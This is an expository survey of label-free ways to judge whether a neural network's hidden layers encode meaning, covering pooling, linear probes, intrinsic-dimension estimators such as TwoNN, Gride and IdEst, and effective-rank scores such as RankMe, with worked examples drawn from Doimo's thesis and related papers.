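# Judging whether a neural network's hidden layer encodes meaning when no labels are available

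## Hidden layers, meaning, and measuring without labels

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using weights set during training, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes on a new list of numbers, called activations. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the list a hidden layer produces for an input is that input's hidden representation at that layer. Researchers often want to know which hidden layers arrange inputs by meaning, for example by placing photographs of dogs close to photographs of wolves and far from photographs of trucks. They have a standard test for this when the photographs are labelled, but they disagree about what the several rival tests for unlabelled photographs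 show.

### From activations to a point cloud

Doimo's doctoral thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), examines ResNet152, a network of about 150 layers that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Each photograph enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each of 224 × 224 pixels. The last hidden layer holds 2,048 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. Doimo ran 90,000 photographs through the network, 300 from each of 300 categories, and obtained a set of 90,000 points, called a point cloud, at every layer he studied. The same photographs form a different cloud at each layer. A layer has semantic structure if inputs with similar content lie near each other in its cloud or share directions.

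*Layer by Layer* (Skean et al., 2025) compared all the layers of three models on a large collection of text tasks. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network. Using the final layer by default therefore usually means worse performance, but finding a better layer this way requires labelled tasks.

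With transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, there is a further step. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words, or small patches of an image) and computes a separate vector for each token at each layer. To get one point per sentence or per image, the researcher has to collapse these vectors into one, which is known as pooling. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) gives the two most common rules for a text of *T* tokens with vectors *h*₁ to *h*_T:

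- last-token pooling: *h* = *h*_T
- mean pooling: *h* = (*h*₁ + … + *h*_T) / *T*

In a language model that reads from left to right, the last token's vector depends on every token before it, so it can summarize the whole text. Averaging the token vectors counts every token equally, which dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) adds a rule that keeps the largest value on each axis across tokens. This rule preserves such rare signals but is sensitive to outliers. It performed best on two of the paper's three classification tasks, and the last token performed best on the other.

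Some networks also add a class token, which stands for no particular word or patch. Training shapes its vector to describe the whole input. The language model BERT made this the convention for similar models. The Vision Transformer, an image classifier, cuts a photograph into 196 patches and adds one class token. Each patch and the class token has a vector of 1,024 numbers, and Doimo keeps only the class token's vector. For Image GPT, which generates pictures pixel by pixel, he instead averages the vectors across all positions.

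*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts in three language models. A simple classifier, trained on the pooled vectors, had to tell passages that express a concept from passages that do not. Its score was the probability that it ranked a random passage expressing the concept above a random passage that did not, so 0.5 is chance. The best rule averaged 0.7799, and using the last token averaged 0.7640. Several concepts were so easy that every rule did well on them, which narrowed the average gap. On concepts of medium difficulty, the gap was between 0.042 and 0.113. Two studies of "layer 16" in the same model may therefore be describing rather different sets of vectors if they use different pooling rules.

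### Linear probes, and why labels may be missing

When labels exist, the usual tool is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced under that name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The researcher freezes the network, records the hidden representation *h* of each labelled input at one layer, and trains a small classifier on these vectors. The classifier computes a score *w*_k · *h* + *b*_k for each category *k* and picks the category with the highest score. Because it can draw only flat boundaries, high accuracy on inputs held back from training means that such boundaries can separate the categories at that layer. Alain and Bengio found that separability rose steadily with depth in the classifiers they examined. Doimo trained probes on 75,000 of his photographs, tested them on the other 15,000, and found that accuracy rose almost linearly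 across the layers of ResNet152.

This is roughly what one would expect in a network trained to classify, because the training objective forces the categories apart at the output and the effect reaches back into earlier layers. In self-supervised learning, by contrast, the designers make up a task whose answers are already in the data, such as predicting a hidden word from the words around it. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), the report on a large image model from Meta, lists some of the tasks that people have tried for images: guessing the relative position of two patches, putting shuffled patches back in order, filling in a hole, and restoring colour. Another family, contrastive learning, trains a network to give two altered copies of one image similar representations and to keep different images apart. None of these tasks specifies categories, and none determines in advance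 at which layer categories will be easiest to read.

Labels for a probe may be missing for practical reasons. *Transcending the Annotation Bottleneck* (2026), on biology and medicine, points to the scarcity of good labels, the cost of experts' time and experts' biases. Siméoni and colleagues add remote sensing, astronomy and particle physics to the fields whose data often come without descriptions. Even where labels exist, probing takes time and money, and Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, observe that there are now too many public models to probe each one for every new use. They also cite earlier evidence that probes and other label-based tests can rank the same models differently from task to task. In a young field, the most interesting grouping may be one that nobody has named yet, so no set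 of labels could contain it.

### Three things "semantic" can mean

People who call a layer semantic may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Saying that a hidden layer encodes meaning may mean that it groups things as people do. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s. People in those experiments had rated how typical each item was of its category, such as how good an example of a bird a robin is. The researchers clustered the items by their representations in more than 40 language models. Every model recovered the human categories better than chance, but for most models, the correlation with the human typicality ratings stayed below 0.2. A layer can therefore group items much as people do but poorly reflect how typical people consider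 each item.

Engineers more often mean that the layer supports later tasks, whether or not a person would recognise its groups. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes two requirements for this. The layer must contain information relevant to the task, and the information must be in a format that a simple decoder can use. The signals that leave the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but a linear classifier can extract it only after further processing in the brain. Information alone would be a poor standard, because processing cannot add information about an input, so no hidden layer could contain more of it than the raw pixels. Whether a layer is useful also depends on the task. The texture of a maze's walls, for example, helps a rat find a place to climb out but not the way through.

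The most demanding claim is that the network uses the structure. According to Harding (2023), as summarised in *Representation in large language models* (2025), a pattern of activations counts as a representation only if the system uses the information in it to do its task. A probe cannot establish this. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models on data where some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations. To demonstrate use, a researcher has to change the activations and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

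A score computed from a point cloud of recorded activations doesn't measure what the network does with them afterwards. It can be evidence about how the activations relate to human categories or later tasks, but without an intervention, it isn't evidence about whether the network uses their structure.

### Where labels come in

A label-free method may use labels to check its score afterwards, but not to compute it. Linear probes and nearest-neighbour classification use labels to compute their scores. Doimo looks for regions where the points of a cloud crowd together, which takes no labels, and then compares the groups he finds with the categories of ImageNet, the labelled photograph collection his images come from. Without labels, a linear probe is "blind", as he puts it, but the number, size and arrangement of the groups can still be computed. A method stays label-free only if the results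 of the check don't influence it. A researcher who tries ten settings and keeps the one that best matches the labels has used the labels to compute the score.

Labels can also enter a test through paired data or a list of concepts. Testing whether a layer places a sentence close to its translation requires sentence pairs that a translator has matched by meaning. Captions bring human judgement to images in the same way. A concept list does so more explicitly. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (2022) scores image representations by how well known concepts predict the cluster into which an image falls, so it needs images already labelled for textures, object types, parts and so on.

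Lao (2026), in *Position*, traces human influence further back, to the training of the network. The makers of ImageNet organised it around word senses from a dictionary database, and photographers tend to centre the object of interest. In contrastive learning, someone has to decide which alterations leave an image's content intact. Mirroring a photograph, for example, is harmless for most objects but can reverse the meaning of a road sign. Even DINOv3, which Siméoni and colleagues trained without labels, had some ImageNet images in its training data. Lao considers such choices unavoidable and often useful, and he notes that some of the structure a network can exploit comes from geometry or motion and owes little to human categories. He objects when people credit a method with discovering what it inherited from these choices. If a hidden layer in a self-supervised network groups images by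 ImageNet category, part of the credit may therefore belong to the people who collected the images.

### Doimo's question and a small test case

Doimo's thesis, written at SISSA, a graduate school in Trieste, is dated November 2022 and appeared on the preprint server arXiv in October 2025. It ends with a few open questions, the last of which is what measures can reveal the semantics of hidden representations when labels are unavailable. Image GPT prompted this question. Although the network was trained without labels, ImageNet categories were easiest to read from its middle layers, where the cloud of representations had a low intrinsic dimension (roughly, the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally).

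An invented example shows why the question is hard. Take four sentences, two about animals and two about vehicles, each in English and Italian:

- a: "I see an ox" / "Vedo un bue"
- b: "I see an elephant" / "Vedo un elefante"
- c: "I see a car" / "Vedo un'automobile"
- d: "I see a motorcycle" / "Vedo una moto"

Suppose two layers each give every sentence a single number, so the point cloud lies on a line. In both layers and both languages, the four points sit at 0, 1, 10 and 11.5. The meaning layer orders the sentences by topic, and the form layer orders them by noun length, from "ox" to "motorcycle" in English and from "bue" to "automobile" in Italian.

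| Position | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning layer, English | a | b | c | d |
| Meaning layer, Italian | a | b | c | d |
| Form layer, English | a | c | b | d |
| Form layer, Italian | a | d | b | c |

Both layers have two tight groups separated by a wide gap. The groups are animals and vehicles in the meaning layer, and short and long nouns in the form layer, where each group contains one animal and one vehicle. Any score that depends only on the four English positions must be the same for both layers. The translations can help tell the layers apart, because c and d swap positions between the languages in the form layer.

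Researchers have proposed six main kinds of criterion:

- Low intrinsic dimension. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, recommend intermediate layers where the dimension reaches a relative minimum. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, associate linguistic abstraction with layers where it is high.
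- Effective rank, a count of the linear directions over which the cloud spreads. Garrido and colleagues proposed the score RankMe in 2023, a year after Agrawal and colleagues had proposed a relative of it, α-ReQ.
- Mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The information bottleneck of Tishby and colleagues (2000) favours representations that keep what is relevant to a task and discard the rest.
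- Clusters and density peaks, which Doimo uses. Tsitsulin and colleagues (2023) proposed a simpler clustering score that measures how far a cloud departs from an even spread over a sphere.
- Agreement between representations of the same content. Acevedo and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations of text and images*, compare sentences with their translations and images with their captions.
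- Alignment with human concepts, which Shani and colleagues test against psychologists' categories and Bau and colleagues (2017) against images labelled pixel by pixel.

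## Low intrinsic dimension as a sign of meaning

Photographs of dogs differ in breed, pose, lighting, background and camera angle. If a layer's activations change with all of these, describing the layer's point cloud takes many coordinates. Specifying only the category takes far fewer. Ten yes-or-no coordinates can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 categories, enough for ImageNet's 1,000. So if abstraction means discarding variation that does not matter, layers that arrange inputs by meaning should have a low intrinsic dimension (ID).

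Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, gave early evidence that a few coordinates can preserve most of a representation's accuracy. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of one network's 512-number image representation at 19, then trained a second network to compress the representation into 19 numbers. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories fell from 83.4% to 77.0%.

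Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, tested the idea of discarded variation more directly. They brightened each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by a random amount that was the same for all its pixels. Brightness then dominated the distances between images, and the measured ID of the raw images fell from about 13 to about 3. A small network trained on the altered images still classified about 98% of them correctly. The ID of its representations rose in the first layers and then fell, whereas with the original digits there was no initial rise. The researchers suggest that the early layers remove the brightness differences, which uncovers the other variation, and that the later layers discard whatever does not help to identify the digit.

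But in this experiment the raw pixels had a low ID because of brightness, which is unrelated to the digit an image shows. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) makes the general point that multiplying one coordinate of any cloud of points by a large enough factor reduces the measured dimension to one. A low ID is therefore better evidence of abstraction after the initial rise than before it.

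### Estimating the dimension from two neighbours

Most of this evidence comes from an estimator called TwoNN, which Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, TwoNN uses only the distances *r*₁ and *r*₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The ratio μ = *r*₂ / *r*₁ is always at least 1 and tends to be closer to 1 in higher dimensions.

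The derivation assumes that points fall independently of each other and that their density is constant out to the second neighbour. It then runs as follows:

1. In *d* dimensions, the volume of a ball of radius *r* is proportional to *r*^*d*. Let *v*₁ be the volume of the ball that reaches the first neighbour, and *v*₂ the volume of the shell between the first and second neighbours.
2. Under the assumptions, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are independent draws from the same exponential distribution, whose rate is the density of points.
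3. Their ratio is *R* = *v*₂ / *v*₁ = μ^*d* − 1. The density of points cancels out, and the probability that *R* exceeds a value *t* is 1 / (1 + *t*).
4. The probability that μ exceeds a value *m* is therefore *m*^(−*d*). Differentiating gives the probability density of μ, which is *f*(μ) = *d* · μ^−(*d*+1) for μ ≥ 1.
5. For *N* points, treated as independent, the log-likelihood is *N* ln *d* − (*d* + 1) Σ ln μᵢ. Setting its derivative to zero gives the estimate *d* = *N* / Σ ln μᵢ.

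Suppose four points have the ratios 1.1, 1.2, 1.05 and 1.3. Their natural logarithms are 0.095, 0.182, 0.049 and 0.262, which add up to 0.589. The estimate is 4 / 0.589, or about 6.8. (In practice, researchers use hundreds or thousands of points.)

Because the method looks only at close neighbours, it can handle curved surfaces. Facco and colleagues tried it on a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space and estimated its dimension as 2.01. But a few points with very large ratios can distort the estimate. For a 20-dimensional cloud with many outliers, they used an equivalent version of the method that fits a straight line to the distribution of ratios. They got 6.05 with all the points and 22.16 after dropping the 10% with the largest ratios.

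### Noise, scale and underestimation

The dimension of real data depends on the scale at which it is measured. A thin wire is one-dimensional from a distance, but at distances smaller than its thickness it is three-dimensional. Similarly, small random errors in every coordinate make a cloud of points appear high-dimensional when a method compares only very close neighbours.

Facco and colleagues therefore repeat the estimate on smaller and smaller random subsets. Neighbours are farther apart in a smaller subset, so the scale of the estimate increases. If the estimate stays constant over a range of scales, they take that value as the relevant dimension. The drawback is that most of the data go unused at the larger scales.

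Doimo and his colleagues developed Gride to avoid this. It keeps all the points and compares more distant neighbours: the second with the fourth, the fourth with the eighth, and so on. For the ratio μ of the distance to neighbour 2*k* over the distance to neighbour *k*, the same assumptions give the density

*f*(μ) = *d* (μ^*d* − 1)^(*k*−1) / [*B*(*k*, *k*) · μ^((2*k*−1)*d*+1)],

where *B* is the beta function, a standard normalising factor. With *k* = 1 this is the TwoNN formula. For larger *k* there is no closed expression for the best *d*, but a computer finds it in a fraction of a second. On a noisy one-dimensional spiral in three-dimensional space, Gride gave 1.006 at a scale where TwoNN still gave 1.3.

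Estimates of intrinsic dimension do not always show a clear plateau across scales. For MNIST images of the digit one, they ranged from 8 to 13 depending on the scale. A narrow confidence interval can also exclude the true dimension. On a two-dimensional cloud, Gride with *k* = 256 gave 1.930 ± 0.001 because the density was no longer constant over such large neighbourhoods.

In *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026) choose the scale automatically. Their method starts from the TwoNN estimate and enlarges the neighbourhood of each point until a statistical test detects a change in density. It then re-estimates the dimension from these neighbourhoods and repeats both steps until the estimate stabilises. The researcher still has to set the test's threshold, and Di Noia and colleagues accept that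 experts in the field have to decide how much of the data to count as noise.

High dimensions cause a different error, which is that the estimate comes out too low. Doimo drew 32,000 points at random from a 50-dimensional cube, and Gride estimated the dimension as 34 at the smallest scale and 30 at a larger one. In many dimensions, a large share of the points lie near the boundary of the cloud, where the assumption of constant density fails. The ratios for different dimensions also become hard to tell apart. The formula above implies a median ratio of 2 in one dimension, 1.07 in ten and 1.014 in 50. Ansuini and colleagues treat any estimate above about 20 as a lower bound. The error would do little harm if researchers only compared layers and it always preserved their order, but the assumption that it does has been disputed.

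### Spanning trees

A minimum spanning tree connects all the points of a cloud with straight links, without loops, using the smallest possible total length. The dimension of the cloud determines how fast this length grows as points are added. Along a line of fixed length, extra points barely change the tree's length. In a square, *n* points lie roughly 1/√*n* apart and the tree has *n* − 1 links, so its length grows like √*n*. In *d* dimensions it grows like *n*^((*d*−1)/*d*).

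To estimate *d*, a researcher builds trees on random subsets of increasing size *n*, plots the logarithm of tree length against the logarithm of *n*, and fits a straight line with slope *m*. The estimate is *d* = 1 / (1 − *m*). A slope of 0.5 gives 2, a slope of 0.95 gives 20, and a slope of 0.96 gives 25, so in high dimensions small errors in the slope cause large errors in the estimate.

In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) prefer this estimator to TwoNN for self-supervised networks. They illustrate why with up to 200 points spaced evenly along a helix. The spanning tree gives the correct answer, 1, while the TwoNN estimate goes to infinity. Every point except the two at the ends has one neighbour on each side at the same distance, so μ = 1 and ln μ = 0. The sum of the logarithms in the TwoNN formula therefore stays almost constant as *N* grows.

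Even spacing breaks TwoNN's assumption that points fall independently. Mordacq and colleagues argue that self-supervised training breaks it too, because the training objective makes the positions of points depend on each other. This is plausible, but the helix is an extreme case and doesn't show how far real representations depart from independence. The theorem for the spanning tree's growth rate also assumes independent points, although it allows their density to vary.

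### The rise and fall in image classifiers

Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 deep image classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet152. They used 500 images from each of the seven largest ImageNet categories and estimated the ID of each category separately. In nearly all the networks, the average ID rose in the early layers and then fell steadily. In most, it peaked at 100 to 120, between 20% and 40% of the way through the network, and ended near 10.

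They then measured the last hidden layer again, with about 2,000 training images from all categories. The ID ranged from about 12 in ResNet152 to about 25 in AlexNet. Its correlation with the error rate on new images was 0.94 across the 14 networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets. An error means that the right category was not among the network's five best guesses. When they trained a small network on shuffled labels, its ID grew towards the output instead of falling.

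These results made low ID a serious candidate, but the correlation is across the last hidden layers of different networks, so it doesn't show that the layer with the lower ID within one network is the more meaningful one. Doimo used Gride on his 90,000 photographs and found the same rise and fall in ResNet152, with ID highest at layer 34 and about 20 at the output. The pattern formed within the first 13 of 90 passes through the training images. Probe accuracy rises steadily with depth in this network, so ID and accuracy rose together from the pixels to layer 34, and a falling ID went with easier-to-read categories only in the later layers.

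Doimo also asked whether the relation holds for single categories. He estimated the ID at the output of ResNet152 for each of the 895 ImageNet categories that have 1,300 training images, and found values from 13 to 29, with an average of 19. The correlation between a category's ID and how accurately the network classifies it was very small. Categories with low ID should be classified most accurately if low ID is a sign that the network has captured them well. Doimo concludes that the relation found by Ansuini and colleagues holds only for whole representations compared across architectures.

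### Two peaks in Image GPT

A classifier is a weak test of a label-free measure, because training on labels already makes its last layers both compact and organized by category. Image GPT is a better test because it was trained without labels.

Doimo measured the small, medium and large versions of this network, which have 24, 36 and 48 blocks of layers, on the same 90,000 photographs. In the small version, the ID rises and falls once, much as in ResNet152. In the medium version and most clearly in the large one, the ID has two peaks with a dip between them. At the output, the ID returns to about its value at the input, as expected of a network that has to produce realistic images.

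The dip falls in the middle layers, where ImageNet categories are easiest to read, so a researcher could have found those layers without labels by looking for a dip between two peaks. This is probably the most suggestive result in favour of low ID as a sign of meaning.

The two peaks also formed at different times. After about 260,000 training steps, the large version had only the first, around layer 12. Over the remaining 740,000 steps, the ID near layer 41 grew to 28, while the ID in the dip fell from 25 to 24.2. Doimo hypothesizes that the network first learns the abstractions it needs, which it encodes in its middle layers, and then learns to refine the details of the images it generates. He offers this cautiously and says he has no neat interpretation of the double peak.

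This result calls for caution because the final difference between the dip and the second peak is less than four dimensions, in a range where the estimator underestimates the ID. The dip is also only a local minimum. The ID grows from the input into the hidden layers, so a rule that chose the lowest value could pick the input or the output. The small version has no such dip. In language models, Cheng and colleagues link abstraction to a high ID instead.

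### IdEst and self-supervised image models

The broadest evidence for low ID as a sign of meaning comes from Mordacq and colleagues (ICML 2026). Their measure, IdEst, is the spanning-tree estimate of ID for the representation that a network would pass to a classifier, computed from 50,000 images. They compared IdEst with the accuracy of linear probes across 33 image models, including some trained on images alone and some trained on images with captions.

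Models with a lower intrinsic dimension (ID) tended to have higher accuracy. The Spearman correlation between ID and accuracy was about −0.8 across four image collections and −0.74 on ImageNet alone. RankMe, the effective-rank score, had a correlation of 0.49 with ImageNet accuracy. The ID measured on ImageNet also predicted accuracy on other collections, such as photographs of plants and animals. For the largest version of DINOv2, IdEst took 13 minutes, compared with 323 minutes to train a probe.

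#### The bound behind it

Mordacq and colleagues base their expectation on a theorem from Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*. Suppose a network fits all its *N* training examples perfectly. Its expected error on new examples is then at most of the order of

*K* · *N*^(−1/*d*),

where *d* is the ID of the representation and *K* limits how sharply the error measure can change. The idea is that *N* examples cover a low-dimensional space more densely, so a new example is likely to fall near one the network has already fitted. With a million examples, *N*^(−1/*d*) is about 0.25 for *d* = 10 and about 0.50 for *d* = 20.

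This is a reason to prefer a low ID, but it doesn't predict accuracy, because the formula only gives an upper limit. Two networks with the same *d* can fall different distances below that limit, as Mordacq and colleagues acknowledge. Konz and Mazurowski studied supervised convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier, and assumed for simplicity that the ID is the same throughout the dataset. Doimo's range of 13 to 29 across categories suggests this is at best an approximation.

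A more basic problem is that the formula assumes the network has fitted the labels. A network that gave every image the same representation would have an ID of zero, the lowest possible, but no classifier could use that representation to tell the images apart. Low ID can be a good sign only if the representation still contains the relevant differences.

#### Choosing between training runs

The 33 models differ in size, design and training data, any of which could affect both ID and accuracy. A second test removes most of these differences. Mordacq and colleagues trained the same network many times with different settings, such as the learning rate, and checked which run each label-free score would select. They compared IdEst, which selects the run with the lowest ID, with RankMe and α-ReQ.

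They used three self-supervised methods. VICReg brings together the representations of two altered copies of an image while keeping the coordinates varied and uncorrelated. DINO trains one network to match the output of another on a different view of the same image. I-JEPA predicts the representation of one part of an image from another part. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, of the run selected using each score from all the settings tried.

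| Method and network | Worst to best run | α-ReQ | RankMe | IdEst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 37.5–69.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.5 |
| DINO, ViT-S | 48.4–69.1 | 58.6 | 63.6 | 65.5 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 57.9–68.4 | 63.0 | 67.3 | 67.6 |
| I-JEPA, ViT-B | 49.0–66.5 | 49.0 | 61.9 | 66.4 |

IdEst never picked a very poor run here, while α-ReQ picked the worst one for I-JEPA. On VICReg, though, IdEst did clearly worse than RankMe, which picked the best run. Mordacq and colleagues point out that VICReg's training objective rewards a high effective rank, which favours RankMe. IdEst did worse in some of the narrower comparisons. When only VICReg's learning rate varied, accuracy ranged from 62.2% to 66.5%, and IdEst picked a run with 62.3%. When only one of DINO's temperature settings varied, RankMe picked a run with 67.8% and IdEst one with 65.6%.

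With the network and data fixed, low intrinsic dimension is useful for avoiding bad runs but less reliable for choosing among good ones. Mordacq and colleagues likewise observed that their 33 models were harder to rank when accuracies were close.

#### Two exceptions

Vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with captions, deviate most visibly from the general trend. Mordacq and colleagues attribute the deviation to a known effect of this training, in which image and text representations each occupy a narrow cone and the training objective preserves the gap between the cones. They did not test whether removing this effect would bring the models into line with the trend. Until someone does, comparing CLIP with an image-only model by intrinsic dimension is risky.

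The second exception occurs early in training. IdEst generally fell as accuracy rose during training, but for DINO it was less informative in the first ten epochs (passes through the training images). Mordacq and colleagues describe the representations at that stage as highly constrained and without a stable geometry. Someone monitoring a long training run can wait for this stage to pass. The problem is more serious for anyone who wants to stop unpromising runs early, when a score that takes little compute would save the most.

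### Can the dimension rise at all?

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. They argue that the rise in estimated intrinsic dimension that nearly every study reports in the early layers cannot be a rise in the intrinsic dimension itself.

Almost all the operations in a neural network are Lipschitz, which means that they stretch the distance between two points by no more than some fixed factor *L*. (Standard self-attention, which mixes information between tokens, is Lipschitz only if its inputs stay within bounds.) A Lipschitz layer maps everything in a small ball of radius *r* around a point into a ball of radius *Lr* around the point's new position, so the new ball contains at least as much of the data as the old one. The dimension at a point is the rate at which the share of data in a ball around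 it shrinks as the radius goes to zero. Because that share can't shrink faster after the layer than before it, the layer can lower the dimension or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it.

Measured ID does go up, even within single categories. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates are too low and also fail to track the true ID from layer to layer, so they are unreliable even for comparing layers. The strict definition of ID is useless for text, because there are only countably many possible prompts and a countable set of points has dimension zero at every layer.

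Facco and colleagues had in effect already answered this with the example of a molecule that can, strictly speaking, move in three directions per atom but moves appreciably in only a few. They called the strict count "clearly irrelevant for practical purposes" and set out to count the few directions that matter at a chosen scale. This kind of dimension can rise through a layer. In the brightness experiment, the strict dimension of the altered digits was never 3, but the large variation in brightness hid the other directions. The early layers could make them detectable again by shrinking that variation.

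The reply seems right, but Konz and Mazurowski's bound applies to the true dimension of the representation. If an estimate describes only the directions visible at one scale, the bound no longer explains why a low value should go with high accuracy, and the case for IdEst depends on the observed correlations.

Schulte and Rügamer also suggest reading ID profiles as evidence about how evenly a cloud's variation is spread over linear directions. In both language and image models, the curve of estimated ID across layers closely resembles that of an entropy score for this spread. In the early layers of the language models they studied, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, so the ratios between them move towards 1 and the estimated ID rises.

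Other results make it unlikely that ID and linear dimension are the same thing. Ansuini and colleagues found that in the last hidden layer of one classifier, about 200 linear directions were needed to cover 90% of the variation, while TwoNN gave an ID of about 18. They took this gap as a sign that the point cloud is strongly curved. Mordacq and colleagues, who estimated ID with the spanning tree instead of neighbour ratios, found that as DINO's accuracy improved during training, the ID of its final representation fell and the effective rank rose.

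## Effective rank and spectral entropy

A point cloud can have both a low ID and a high effective rank. One example is a closed curve whose points have the 20 coordinates cos *k*θ and sin *k*θ, for *k* from 1 to 10, as the angle θ goes once round a circle. The single number θ determines each point, so the ID is 1. But if the points are evenly spaced in θ, all 20 coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated, so the cloud spreads equally over 20 linear directions and its effective rank is 20.

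A high effective rank is attractive because the extra directions let a linear probe read more distinctions from the layer. The probe's flat boundary crosses an ordinary circle, with only the coordinates cos θ and sin θ, in at most two places, so it can only separate one arc from the rest. It can cross the 20-dimensional curve in up to 20 places, which is enough to assign ten separate arcs to one category and the ten arcs between them to another.

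### Separability and collapse

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *RankMe*, base their case for high rank partly on a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. Give *N* points random labels from two categories. If the points lie in general position in *R* dimensions, the probability that a flat boundary through the origin separates the categories is

2^(1−*N*) · [C(*N*−1, 0) + C(*N*−1, 1) + … + C(*N*−1, *R*−1)],

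where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For 20 points, the probability is about 1% in five dimensions, 50% in ten and 99% in fifteen.

The labels in this theorem are random, however. Additional directions make it easier to separate any arbitrary half of the photographs from the other half, just as they make it easier to separate dogs from wolves. The theorem therefore supports high rank as a sign of capacity, but it doesn't show whether the layer uses that capacity to encode meaning.

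Garrido and colleagues also argue that low rank limits how closely a linear probe can fit the correct answers. The probe's category scores for all the inputs form a table whose rank can exceed the rank of the representations by at most one, so the probe cannot closely match a table of correct answers with a much higher rank. They conclude that the best possible training accuracy rises with rank until the rank passes the number of categories. This conclusion is too strong for accuracy, because a probe only has to give the right category the highest score, which it can do in two dimensions for any number of tight groups arranged around a circle.

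In practice, the main worry is collapse. A self-supervised network trained to give two altered copies of an image similar representations can succeed by ignoring most differences between images. In complete collapse, every image gets the same representation. In dimensional collapse, the representations vary, but only along a few of the available directions. A sudden fall in effective rank is a warning sign of either, and it takes little computation to detect.

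### RankMe and its relatives

To compute RankMe, a researcher puts the representations of *N* inputs into a table *Z* with one row per input and finds its singular values σ₁, σ₂, and so on. These measure how far the cloud extends along each of its perpendicular main directions: σ_k² is the sum of the squared coordinates of all the points along direction *k*. Dividing each singular value by their total gives shares *p*_k that add up to 1, and

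RankMe(*Z*) = exp(−Σ *p*_k ln *p*_k).

The sum inside the brackets is the Shannon entropy of the shares, which is largest when all the shares are equal. For the singular values (4, 4, 4, 4), each share is 1/4, the entropy is ln 4, and RankMe is 4. For (13, 1, 1, 1), the shares are 0.8125, 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.0625, the entropy is 0.169 + 3 × 0.173 = 0.689, and RankMe is 1.99. Both tables vary in four directions, but in the second, most of the variation is in one direction.

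Four other scores reward or penalise the same kind of spread:

- α-ReQ assumes that the eigenvalues λ_i of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the main directions, fall off as *i*^(−α). It estimates α as the steepness of a straight line fitted to the eigenvalues on logarithmic axes. The preferred value is about 1. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022), a forerunner of the score, found such power laws in the intermediate layers of three kinds of image network, and better performance where α was closer to 1.
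- NE-Sum is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one.
- Self-Cluster, which Tsitsulin and colleagues introduced in *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (2023), scales every representation to length 1 and adds up the squared cosines of the angles between all pairs. It then rescales the total so that an even spread over the sphere scores 0 and a single point scores 1.
- Diffusion spectral entropy starts from a table of similarities between inputs, which decrease with distance according to a bell curve. After correcting for local crowding, it takes the entropy of the table's eigenvalues.

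Diffusion spectral entropy depends heavily on the width of the bell curve. If the curve is very narrow, each point counts as similar only to itself, and if it is very wide, all points count as alike. In either case, the score becomes insensitive to how the points are arranged. *Exploring the Manifold of Neural Networks Using Diffusion Geometry* (2024) found higher entropy in more accurate networks, in three groups of 200 classifiers with different training settings, but all of those networks were trained with labels.

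In *Information-Theoretic Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (2026), Kuznetsov, Butakov and colleagues showed that rank, effective rank and NE-Sum all belong to the family of Rényi entropies. The Rényi entropy of order *q* is ln(Σ *p*_k^*q*) / (1 − *q*), and its exponential is a count of directions. At order 0, it counts every direction with any variation, which is the ordinary rank. As *q* approaches 1, it becomes the exponential of the Shannon entropy, and as *q* grows without limit, it approaches 1 divided by the largest share. Self-Cluster also belongs to this family, because for vectors of length 1 it is a rescaled Σ *p*_k² and so depends only on the entropy of order 2.

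The definitions also differ in whether they take shares of the singular values or of their squares. Here are the resulting counts for (13, 1, 1, 1):

| Order | Shares of singular values | Shares of squared singular values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 (rank) | 4 (rank) |
| 1 | 1.99 (RankMe) | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.49 | 1.04 |
| Infinity | 1.23 | 1.02 (NE-Sum) |

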